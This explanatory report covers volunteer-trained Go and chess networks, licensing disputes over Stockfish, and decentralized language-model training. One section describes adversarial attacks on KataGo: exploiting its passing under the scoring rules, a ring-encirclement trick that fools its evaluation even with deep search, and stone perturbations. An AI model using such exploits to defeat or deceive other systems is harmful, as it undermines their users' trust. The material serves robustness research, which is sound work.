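Better engine code can raise playing strength even if the network stays the same. According to the status report, engine work, including faster search and GPU code, was a significant part of why Lc0 was competitive in its latest TCEC season.

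Runs without volunteers can also plateau. Braun's run on one rented machine gained only 3 Elo in its last nine hours. Not all volunteer runs plateau, since KataGo's newest network was also its strongest in November 2026. KataGo had recently switched to transformers and adopted networks that outsiders had trained, so its gains did not come from more self-play alone.

### What KataGo's ratings measure

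By November 2026 volunteers' computers had played about 2.1 million rating games for KataGo. Each network plays many different opponents in these games. A rating based on a single opponent could be badly wrong, because network A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

All the opponents are still KataGo networks, and the KataGo project warns that the ratings may be mildly inflated for this reason. A new network learns from games played by its recent predecessors, so it may become better at beating them than at playing Go in general. A mistake that all the networks share also won't show up in the ratings, because no opponent will punish it.

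The games give both sides the same number of playouts, in the middle to high hundreds, rather than the same time. The project chose this because volunteers' hardware varies so much, but it favours large, slow networks. According to KataGo, each doubling of speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo. If a new network is rated 300 Elo above an old one but takes twice as long per playout, its lead at equal time would be only 50 to 150 Elo. If it took four times as long, it would be somewhere between level and 200 Elo behind.

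### An opponent that plays badly and wins

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a shared mistake of this kind in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which was possible because anyone can download the weights.

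The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Computer Go normally uses rules under which every stone left on the board counts as alive, even if human players would agree to remove it. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo, far ahead, passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the hopeless stones deprived KataGo of the territory around them. Many Go players regarded this as a technicality. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it no longer passed in such positions, and trained a new adversary.

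The second adversary beat KataGo at Go itself. It let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that are superhuman against ordinary opponents, and it still won most games when KataGo used ten million playouts per move. Deeper search did not solve the problem because search relies on the network's evaluations, which were wrong in nearly all the positions it examined.

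The adversary was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs, but its trick was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play.

A centrally trained program had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had trained in a data centre. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat either program. Careless or malicious volunteers can't have caused the weakness in ELF OpenGo, because none took part in its training. Self-play, which all three projects used, is a more likely cause. In self-play, neither side tries to build such rings, so they seldom occur and the network gets little chance to correct its evaluation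 of them. AlphaZero was trained in the same way and may well have the same weakness, but only DeepMind could test this.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues reported another weakness. They added one or two stones to a position that should not have changed the best move. Adding two such stones made KataGo play a losing move in positions from 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's games. KataGo used only 50 playouts in this test and would probably resist better with a normal search.

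Chess networks also make such errors. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr gave Lc0 pairs of equivalent positions, such as a position and its mirror image, and sometimes got opposite evaluations. They did not train an opponent to exploit these errors, so the result is much weaker than the one in Go.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's project responded by having its volunteers' computers start a small share of self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups, beginning around the end of 2022, so that the network would train on them often enough to learn to evaluate them correctly. This worked against the original adversary.

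In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, tested three defences by training a new adversary against each.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, as of December 2023 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against one new adversary after another | 81% |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% |

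Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. In each round of the second defence, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and the next adversary then found a slightly different version of the attack. The defended programs thus learned to recognise particular attacks but not to judge rings correctly in general.

The third defence was a transformer, which tested one explanation for the weakness: a convolutional network might count a ring's liberties more than once as information travels round it from point to point. A transformer should not have this problem, but this one was still vulnerable, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 is no reason to assume that the weakness has gone, although its current networks are much stronger than the one in the experiment and have had years of training on ring positions.

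The attack hardly matters to most users, who analyse their own games, because such positions seldom arise unless someone aims for them. It matters more for interpreting Elo ratings, which average over the opponents a program has met. A program could be far stronger than every human on average and still lose to one who knew the attack.

### What bugs have cost

Bugs have mostly delayed the volunteer projects. They slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's run, but even if that part was entirely wasted, excluding it would reduce KataGo's estimated efficiency advantage only from tenfold to between 8.5 and nine times, so the bugs explain little of the difference. They are also unlikely to have weakened the final network much, because the faulty early games had dropped out of the training window years before the run ended.

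A fault that affects only some positions is harder to notice. KataGo's version 1.16.0 could produce infinite or undefined numbers, especially on large boards or with an extreme komi (the points White receives for moving second). The project warned that this could bias the training data but gave no figure for any damage. On 16 May 2025 it had stopped accepting versions older than 1.16.0 so that all volunteers would use the same data format. For 19 days, until the improved version came out on 4 June, volunteers could not avoid the fault by going back to an older version.

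Version 1.18, released in August 2026, fixed errors in how the program applied the rules when generating games. Such errors can do more harm than a few corrupted numbers, because the rules are the only certain source of information in self-play. A network trained on wrongly scored games learns to win a slightly different game, and this would not show up in its rating if the rating games used the same faulty rules.

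## What the game projects release and what others build from it

Leela Zero, Lc0 and KataGo publish their code, networks and training games online. Other people have used this material to train stronger networks, improve Stockfish and do research that outsiders could not do on AlphaZero, because DeepMind did not publish its networks. Companies have also built products on open engines, and one company ended up in court over Stockfish's licence.

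### What each project publishes

| Project | Code | Networks | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | GPL version 3 or later | the best network, and a weaker one trained on human games | self-play games, some no longer online |
| Lc0 | GPL version 3 or later | finished networks and earlier versions from each run | training games, under the Open Database License |
| KataGo | MIT licence | 958 networks from the public run, and all those from three private runs | 106 million training games and 2.1 million rating games from the public run, and the data from the private runs |

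Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone may use, change and sell a program, but whoever distributes a copy must include the licence text and the source code, with any changes, on the same terms. This condition is called copyleft. KataGo uses the MIT licence, which has no such condition, so a company may put its code into a closed product if it keeps the copyright notice. Copyleft can also restrict a project's own users, so Leela Zero's developers added a special permission for people who combine the program with Nvidia's libraries, which Nvidia does not offer under the GPL.

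The licence for the code does not determine what people may do with the networks and games. Leela Zero's documentation puts the code under the GPL and mentions no licence for anything else. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021), Lc0's developers released the games separately under the Open Database License so that anyone could use them. According to its preamble, Open Data Commons' *ODC Open Database License (ODbL)* is meant to let people share, change and use a database while keeping the same freedom for others.

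KataGo has the most complete archive, which offers the networks and training data from its three private runs as well as the volunteer run. Since April 2025, the program that volunteers run has also recorded data for researchers experimenting with networks that estimate the outcome of each possible move, which KataGo's own networks did not yet do.

Lc0's material is more scattered. The project's servers hold its own networks and games, but its list of older networks also links to GitHub, Google Drive and contributors' own pages. The list marks two networks as "removed" and includes a warning that some links may be out of date. The 2026 storage failure showed that the project's own servers are not a permanent archive either.

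DeepMind, by contrast, has published a selection of AlphaZero's match games and a reimplementation of the method, but not the network or the training games.

### Networks that individuals train on old games

In the original design, one project generated the games and trained the network on them. Because Lc0 publishes its games, anyone with a few powerful GPUs can use them to train a network. This is supervised learning, because the network learns from a fixed collection instead of from new games it plays itself. Training this way can take weeks, whereas volunteers' computers took a year to play the 500 million games that Monroe and Chalmers used. People who train on these games can also change the network's design or the training settings without asking volunteers to install anything.

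For years, Lc0's strongest tournament networks have come from contributors who train on games from the project's runs. In 2020, Lc0 won the TCEC Season 17 Superfinal against Stockfish by 52.5 to 47.5, according to Leela Chess Zero's blog. A contributor called Sergio-V had trained its network, SV-t60-3010, on games from the test 60 run. Another contributor later trained Sergio-V's networks further on test 60 games, and Lc0 used the result in Season 22. Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* gives a version of BT4, trained on games from test 80, as its example of a contributed run.

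Individuals have not always beaten the main runs, however. Lc0 lists its older networks roughly in order of strength. Among those with 30 blocks, test 60's last network ranks above all the contributed ones, but among those with 20 blocks, two contributed networks rank above test 40's last. Contributors' main advantage was probably that they could produce a strong network for the next tournament while the main run was still improving.

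KataGo received two networks from ZhiziGo and an outside researcher in March and April 2026. The MIT licence did not require them to share the networks or the extra training data, so the public run benefited from their generosity.

Other people have adapted KataGo's networks for special purposes, and the project hosts the results on its *Extra Networks* page. One network plays on boards larger than 19×19. The official networks of the time begin to play nonsense on boards more than 30 points wide, and this network beats them there in virtually every game. Its author, Friday9i, is also the eighth-largest contributor of data to the public run. Friday9i spent nearly a year training another network on a single problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection. An earlier KataGo network for the same problem had found new moves in 2019, which human analysts built on.

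Adapting a network usually has drawbacks. A network trained for a few months on 9×9 positions alone is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but it can no longer judge other sizes properly. In 2024, a group of competitive players privately adapted an official network by lowering the learning rate, and they released it the next year. The KataGo project thought it might be slightly stronger than the official networks in normal games, but warned that it might lack later corrections to blind spots. The volunteers' training against the ring attack therefore does not protect people who use a copy that split off earlier.

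### How Lc0's games reached Stockfish

Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network of its own, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), in place of most of its handwritten formulas. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Training the network requires many positions with good evaluations, and Lc0's volunteers had produced billions.

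The collaboration between Stockfish and Lc0 began partly as a joke on April Fools' Day 2021, when an Lc0 developer presented LcFiSh, a version of Lc0 with an NNUE network trained on Lc0's data. Earlier that year, both projects had promised in their release notes to support open data, but nothing formal had followed. On 14 June, Stockfish adopted a network trained on Lc0's data.

Stockfish 14, released soon afterwards, was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Lc0 and billions evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish's developers said the freedom to combine the two collections was essential. They had also enlarged and redesigned the network, so the version's improvement cannot be credited to the Lc0 data alone. According to the Stockfish project, training for version 18 used over 100 billion positions of Lc0 data and followed standard recipes that allow other people to repeat each stage.

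For Stockfish 19, the developers replaced the old evaluations of hundreds of billions of positions with those of a strong Lc0 network, a step they call rescoring. A position from an old game can still be useful even if the network that played it was weak, because a better network can supply a better label. Rescoring can take as little as one run of the network per position, while a new self-play game takes hundreds of runs per move. It also puts all the evaluations on one scale, which matters if the positions come from many sources.

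Lc0's volunteers have therefore helped to train Stockfish, their main rival. It is unclear how much this has hurt Lc0's tournament results, since Stockfish's code and network design improved at the same time. Because Stockfish is popular, many chess players also benefit from Lc0's games without running Lc0.

### How Fishtest differs from self-play training

Fishtest, Stockfish's volunteer system, uses volunteers' computers to play large numbers of games that test changes to the program. A developer proposes a change, such as a new search rule or a new network, and the computers play the changed program against the current one. If the change improves play enough, the developers adopt it. These games resemble the gating matches in Leela Zero, but Fishtest has no equivalent of the self-play games that supplied Leela Zero's training data. A separate program trains Stockfish's networks on GPUs.

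The tests need many volunteers because most changes make little difference. A change worth 2 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. If half the games are draws, a gain of that size reaches twice the standard error after about 60,000 games. These games need no GPU, so people can take part with an ordinary computer.

Bad games also affect the two systems differently. False results in Fishtest could lead the developers to accept a useless change or reject a good one, but they could correct the mistake by testing again. In a self-play run, false games become part of the training data and can affect every network trained on them.

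### Research that needed open networks

DeepMind's researchers studied when AlphaZero's network learned particular chess ideas, but nobody else could repeat the work without the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated it in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* with Lc0's T30 networks, which have AlphaZero's architecture.

Researchers collected chess positions with and without some feature, such as the player to move being in check. They ran the network on these positions and recorded the numbers that each block produced. Then they trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from these numbers alone whether the feature was present. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the network has encoded the feature in a form that is easy to extract. They tested eight chess features, with randomly assigned labels as a check, on 12 networks from different stages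 of training, and found a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The comparison over time is possible because Lc0 publishes its early, weak networks as well as the final ones. It is only approximate, because the number of games between successive Lc0 versions varies.

The ring attack on KataGo also depended on open weights, which let other people check it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that shows the adversary's games, identifies the exact network file, which anyone can download. Without search, this network plays at the level of a top-100 European professional, and the adversary won all 1,000 games against it.

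In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) compared KataGo's play with perfect play, a stricter standard than other programs or human players. They used Go endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly, and studied how the choice of network and the amount of search affected KataGo's mistakes. This requires several networks and control over the search, which a website that only shows KataGo's best move would not offer.

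Open networks also give researchers a starting point for new models. Neubauer (2024) built a model that estimates a Go player's strength from the moves in recent games, using KataGo's network to interpret the positions. The model needs far fewer games than a rating based only on wins and losses. vibego, a small Go network, learned by imitating one of KataGo's networks on positions from KataGo's archive.

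### The dispute over Fat Fritz 2

ChessBase, a German chess software company, released Fat Fritz 2 in early 2021. The program combined Stockfish's code with a new neural network. ChessBase advertised it as the new number one and included neither the text of the GPL nor the source code. According to Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, the company's chief executive, Matthias Wüllenweber, admitted the violation but called it a mistake that the company had rushed to correct within days. The corrected edition came with the source code and what appeared to be a weaker network. Lichess, a free chess site, was not neutral because it relies on Stockfish, but it published Wüllenweber's side.

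The developers then turned to Houdini 6, which ChessBase had sold since 2017 as an original program. Someone had anonymously posted what seemed to be its source code. A Lichess programmer who inspected it found more than 1,000 lines identical to Stockfish's, and comments that mentioned Stockfish. Wüllenweber maintained that Houdini's author had expressed the same ideas in his own words.

The GPL lets a first-time violator regain the licence by correcting the fault within 30 days of being notified. Drukarev (2021) explains in *Stockfish vs. ChessBase and What it Means for GPL v3* that this protection does not cover repeat violations. Six weeks after their first letter, Stockfish's developers told ChessBase that its licence had ended for good. When the company kept selling Fat Fritz 2, two of the developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued it in Munich.

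The judge gave no ruling at the hearing in July 2022, but she expected ChessBase to prove that Houdini did not come from Stockfish. She also seemed to think that ending the licence was reasonable. Her main worry was how to define a ban on a program that keeps changing. The parties settled four months later.

| Issue | What the developers asked for | Settlement of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of Stockfish code | a permanent ban | a one-year ban, then a new GPL licence |
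| Legal costs | ChessBase to pay | each side paid its own lawyers and half the court fees |
| Damages | none | none |
| Future violations | – | a penalty for each, payable to the charity Free Software Foundation Europe |
| Networks that ChessBase offers for Stockfish | – | GPL or a compatible licence |

In the settlement recorded by the Munich court (Landgericht München I, 2022), ChessBase agreed that both products had violated the GPL. It also had to appoint a compliance officer, list its products that contain open-source software, and advertise truthfully. The company may ask the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, to certify a new product in advance, and if it does, the developers must accept the product as compliant. The Conservancy's *SFC Named as Trusted Party To Verify Future Corresponding Source* (2022) describes its task as approving any future source releases, but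 under the settlement this step is voluntary.

FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022) presents the outcome as a victory for copyleft. FSFE is also the charity that would receive the penalties. The victory was partial, and a settlement sets no legal precedent. Public pressure had worked much faster than the court. According to Lichess' *Fat Fritz is not the Only Ripoff*, ChessBase dropped its "new #1" claim and quietly recalled discs without proper attribution after the large chess sites criticised it. The lawsuit took almost 16 months and, according to Stockfish's announcement of the settlement, a great deal of unpaid work and financial support from the community.

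### Near-copies in tournaments

Houdini had also played Stockfish in a final, and ChessBase had to post a notice on web pages including reports of that final and of Houdini winning a TCEC Superfinal. Organisers cannot easily detect this kind of copying if an author keeps the source code secret.

Neural networks make originality harder to define, because a program's search code, network and training data may come from three different groups. Ceres, a chess engine released at the end of 2020, has its own search but can use Lc0's networks. Fat Fritz 2 had its own network but used Stockfish's search. Today's Stockfish has its own code and network, but the network learned from Lc0's evaluations. All three combinations are legal if the developers follow the licences, but a tournament may not want several entrants that would play almost the same moves, so it has to set its own rule on how much of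 an entry must be new.

### What a licence can enforce

Stockfish's developers had a strong claim under the GPL because ChessBase had distributed code they had written. Two of the many contributors could also bring the case without the rest, which helped. Lc0's code is under the same licence, so its programmers could do the same. Volunteers who have only lent a GPU probably could not, because they have written no code.

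The claim is much weaker for networks. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, told Drukarev that extending the GPL to a network trained with GPL code is "a tenuous position". She considers the network closer to data the program uses than to part of the program. The settlement with ChessBase did cover networks, but only because the company agreed to it, so the clause binds nobody else. Someone could therefore probably train a network with Lc0's software, load it into an independently written engine and sell both without publishing the weights.

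The Open Database License might give Lc0 another claim if a company trained a closed network on its games. The licence relies on European database rights and contract as well as copyright. However, it protects databases, and it is uncertain whether a network counts as a version of the database it was trained on. Proving a network's origin would also be difficult. The Houdini case depended on identical lines and comments in the code, but further training changes a network's weights until few match the original.

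The GPL's duties apply to distribution, so a website can run a modified Lc0 on its own servers without releasing its changes. The licence also does not allow extra restrictions on particular uses, so Lc0's developers could not simply add a ban on cheating in online games.

The volunteer projects have probably not made cheating at chess much easier, because Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and strong engines existed long before Lc0. In Go, however, the public had no superhuman program before the open ones of 2017 to 2019, and a cheat today would most likely use KataGo or something built from it. KataGo also offers a network that predicts the moves of players of different ranks, and Lc0 offers "sparring" networks that play at a chosen human level. These are useful for practice and teaching, but cheats who use them may be harder to catch because the moves look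 less like a computer's.

Sites and tournaments are responsible for preventing cheating, and can ban players and compare their moves with an engine's choices. Open networks help investigators, who can run the same programs as the suspects. A model like Neubauer's might also help to spot a player whose moves suddenly become much stronger, though Neubauer designed it to rate players, not to catch cheats.

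## Training language models over the internet with outside contributors

Training a language model has two main stages, and the volunteers' method suits only the second. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works much like self-play, because outsiders can generate attempts for a central machine to learn from.

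Pre-training is harder to spread over the internet, but several groups have done it. The best-documented large model trained this way, Covenant-72B from March 2026, performs about as well as a Meta model of the same size from 2023. Unlike KataGo's volunteers, most contributors to these runs supplied data-centre hardware, and some earned cryptocurrency for it.

### Why pre-training has no unit like a game

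Pre-training uses existing text rather than generated games, so nearly all the computing goes into updating the model's weights, which the game projects did on their central machines. Each step produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the correction for every weight. Machines that share the work must average their gradients before the next step, so each sends and receives a file as large as the model.

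The gradient of a model with 72 billion weights takes up 288 GB at four bytes per number. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, so one upload would take 10.7 hours. Covenant-72B needed about 165,000 steps, going by its batch size and average number of participants, and uploading the gradient at every step would have taken 200 years. Epoch AI calculates 5,000 years in a similar example for a model with 671 billion weights. A Leela Zero game takes up roughly 0.1 MB, nearly three million times less than Covenant-72B's gradient.

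Memory is another obstacle. Training with AdamW, the usual optimiser, requires storing four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 GB, or about 70 times the memory of a 16 GB gaming card.

### Exchanging updates rarely

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets machines work alone for long periods. One round has five steps:

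1. Every machine starts with the same weights.
2. Each machine trains alone on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, known as inner steps.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is a pseudo-gradient, which sums up all the inner steps.
4. The machines exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. A second optimiser, the outer one, applies the average to the starting weights, and the next round begins from the result.

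Suppose one weight starts at 1.000, and after a round machine A has moved it to 0.990 and machine B to 0.998. The pseudo-gradients are 0.010 and 0.002, and their average is 0.006. If the outer optimiser only subtracts the average, both machines continue from 0.994. DiLoCo's original version also adds momentum, a share of the corrections from earlier rounds.

The result differs from ordinary training because each machine drifts towards its own share of the text between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo lost only a little quality with up to 500 inner steps between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of machines, and going from one to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need six times the computing of a centralised run for the same result, but nobody has tested this.

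### Making each update smaller

The machines can also compress what they send. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run by the company Prime Intellect in which machines exchanged updates every 100 steps and used one byte per number instead of four. For each block of numbers, the software divided the range within six standard deviations of the average into 256 intervals and sent only which interval each number fell in. Together the two measures reduced the traffic 400-fold.

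In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went much further with a method called SparseLoCo. It divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in absolute value from each chunk. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, enough to distinguish all 4,096 positions. This shrinks each chunk from 16,384 bytes to 112, a factor of 146.

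The machine saves the other 98% of the numbers, multiplies them by 0.95 and adds them to the next round's pseudo-gradient. If a weight needs the same small correction in every round, its accumulated correction can grow to as much as 20 times the correction from a single round, and may eventually be among the 64 largest in its chunk. Lidin and colleagues say this avoids losing information, but the factor of 0.95 shrinks the saved numbers by 5% every round.

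| Method, applied to 72 billion weights | Size of one update | Upload at 60 megabits per second | Training steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 288 GB | 10.7 hours | 1 |
| INTELLECT-1's method | 72 GB | 2.7 hours | 100 |
| Covenant-72B's method | 2 GB | 4.4 minutes | 30 |

Every machine also has to download the other machines' updates. Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 participants, each exchange took 70 seconds, and no machine exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds uploading a 2 GB update takes more than two minutes and downloading the other 19 takes about ten. The times would be much closer to the reported 70 seconds if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and far beyond an ordinary home connection.

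The difference matters because each round had 20 minutes of computing. Lidin and colleagues report that the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time with a 70-second exchange. A 12-minute exchange would lower that to about 62%. The run finished, so the method works either way, but the speeds it needs are uncertain.

### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 was an early test of this approach at a useful scale. Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Thirty sponsors, all companies or individuals approved by the organisers, supplied the hardware. At most 14 machines ran at a time, each with eight H100s, then Nvidia's leading data-centre GPUs, for a peak of 112 GPUs.

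Training takes about six FLOP (arithmetic operations) per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A run's total computing is therefore roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens processed. For INTELLECT-1 this gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

The machines trained alone for about 38 minutes per round. The exchange then took a median of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over North America, Europe and Asia. The machines spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second.

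People joining and leaving caused more trouble than in a self-play run such as a Go project, where losing a third of the computers would only slow the production of games. When a new machine joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current state from one of them. The team had also tried continuing training during the copying, but this made the new machines' first steps slightly worse. When 4 of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

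Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with Meta's first LLaMA models, which were trained on the same number of tokens in a data centre. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, while LLaMA scored 35.1% with 7 billion weights and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, below both LLaMA models (78.2% and 81.1%). These results are a little weaker than its size would suggest, and LLaMA was already more than a year old. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1's overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small coding model that appeared around the same time and took a similar amount of computing. By that comparison, training over the internet caused little loss of quality.

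### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI pre-trained a model seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 on 1.1 trillion tokens and reported the result in March 2026. Unlike INTELLECT-1's run, this one let anyone join without approval if they had at least eight B200s, Nvidia GPUs a generation newer than the H100. A machine with eight B200s costs as much as a house in many places. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, and from 16.9 on average. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

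At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run used an estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Each round included 20 minutes of computing, so the run must have lasted at least 75 to 80 days.

The table compares the model with two others trained in data centres. LLaMA-2-70B is Meta's model from 2023, and K2 is a research model from LLM360, a project that publishes its whole training process. Lidin and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, without giving the models worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's scores are lower than in its own report. The FLOP totals come from the six-FLOP rule.

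| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 10 | 72 | 65 | 70 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| FLOP (10²³) | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier ones) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
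| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and K2 on three, with less computing than either. Lidin and colleagues attribute its lower scores to differences in the text and the training recipe rather than to the internet connection. The same differences may explain its higher scores, because its training text came from a newer and better-filtered collection than Meta had in 2023. Isolating the effect of training over the internet would require training the same model on the same text in one data centre. The team did this only at small scale, where SparseLoCo improved some of the scores.

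Covenant AI then trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens without using the network of contributors. It beat K2's chat version on a difficult maths test (26.3% to 19.1%) but scored well below it on school maths (63.9% to 79.0%). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI*, that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned" for 2026.

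The organisers still controlled the run centrally. When fewer participants than expected joined, the organisers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps so that the run would last long enough to use all the planned text. When progress stalled after about 110,000 steps, they applied only 65% of each averaged update from then on. Participants supplied computing but had no part in these decisions.

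### What became of the projects

On 10 April 2026, within weeks of the report, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor, the network that had hosted its run. Bittensor is a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) that pays people for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. According to *'It is decentralization theatre'*, a report by the cryptocurrency news site The Block, Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant AI's projects and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. These are one side's claims in a commercial dispute. Dare said that Covenant AI's training work would continue elsewhere.

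The published model was unaffected, because Covenant AI had released the weights, including those from intermediate stages, under the permissive Apache licence. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, reported plans for a far larger run on the same part of the network. Even with SparseLoCo, each update to a trillion-weight model would be 27 GB. Downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take 2.3 hours, so participants would need much faster connections or much longer rounds.

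0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest such model. It says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights, intermediate versions and test results at the end, which suggests that outsiders could not examine the first version. The company's claim is also about training on machines in different places rather than with outside contributors, so it is not directly comparable to Covenant-72B's.

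Nous Research began training Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, using approved participants. Lidin and colleagues, who compete with Nous, tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and found that it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. They describe the project as still in progress, so this is not a final result, but it shows that a run can train on a trillion tokens over the internet without producing a useful model.

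### Splitting the model among small computers

In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant held a full copy of the model, so ordinary computers could not take part. Pluralis Research instead gives each machine a few of the model's layers. A machine runs its layers on a batch of text and passes the output to the machine that holds the next layers. The machines then pass corrections back in reverse order.

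Larger models suit this method better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines send each other but quadruples the computing, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis also reduces the data passed between layers by up to 100 times. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights in this way, and one with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers. The second run is the closest pre-training counterpart to Lc0 and KataGo.

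When a model's layers are split across machines, the machines have to communicate at every step, whereas DiLoCo's machines can work alone for 20 minutes or more. If one machine disappears, the computation stops unless another machine holds the same layers.

### Rollouts in place of games

In reinforcement learning, contributors can generate training data, as volunteers do for Go and chess. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which outside machines produced rollouts, which are attempts at a task, and a trusted cluster at Prime Intellect trained the model on them. The team began with QwQ-32B, an open-weights reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks were 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming problems, all with answers a program could check.

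For each round, the contributors' machines produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above average and an incorrect one is 0.25 below. Training makes correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

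If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and asked for more attempts until it had a full batch. This wasted some of the contributors' work but kept the trainer supplied with problems of suitable difficulty.

The reward also depended on length. Each problem came with a target number of tokens, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. A correct answer of 8,000 tokens to a problem with a target of 10,000 earned 0.4 instead of 1. This was meant to let users choose how long the model thinks, but the model did not learn to keep to the targets in the time available.

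The contributors' machines did about 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster, or roughly 80% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the contributors' share to rise, because harder problems need more attempts for each success. For comparison, about 87% of the GPUs in KataGo's last private run played games.

### Slow connections and small gains

The 32-billion-weight model is much harder to distribute than a Go network. Its file is 62 GB, more than 300 times the size of a large Lc0 network, and sending it to all the machines took 14 minutes on average. Prime Intellect let the trainer continue during the transfer, so the rollouts came from weights that were at least two rounds old. In tests with a much smaller model, rollouts up to four rounds old worked as well as fresh ones. Games that arrive late are similarly harmless in self-play.

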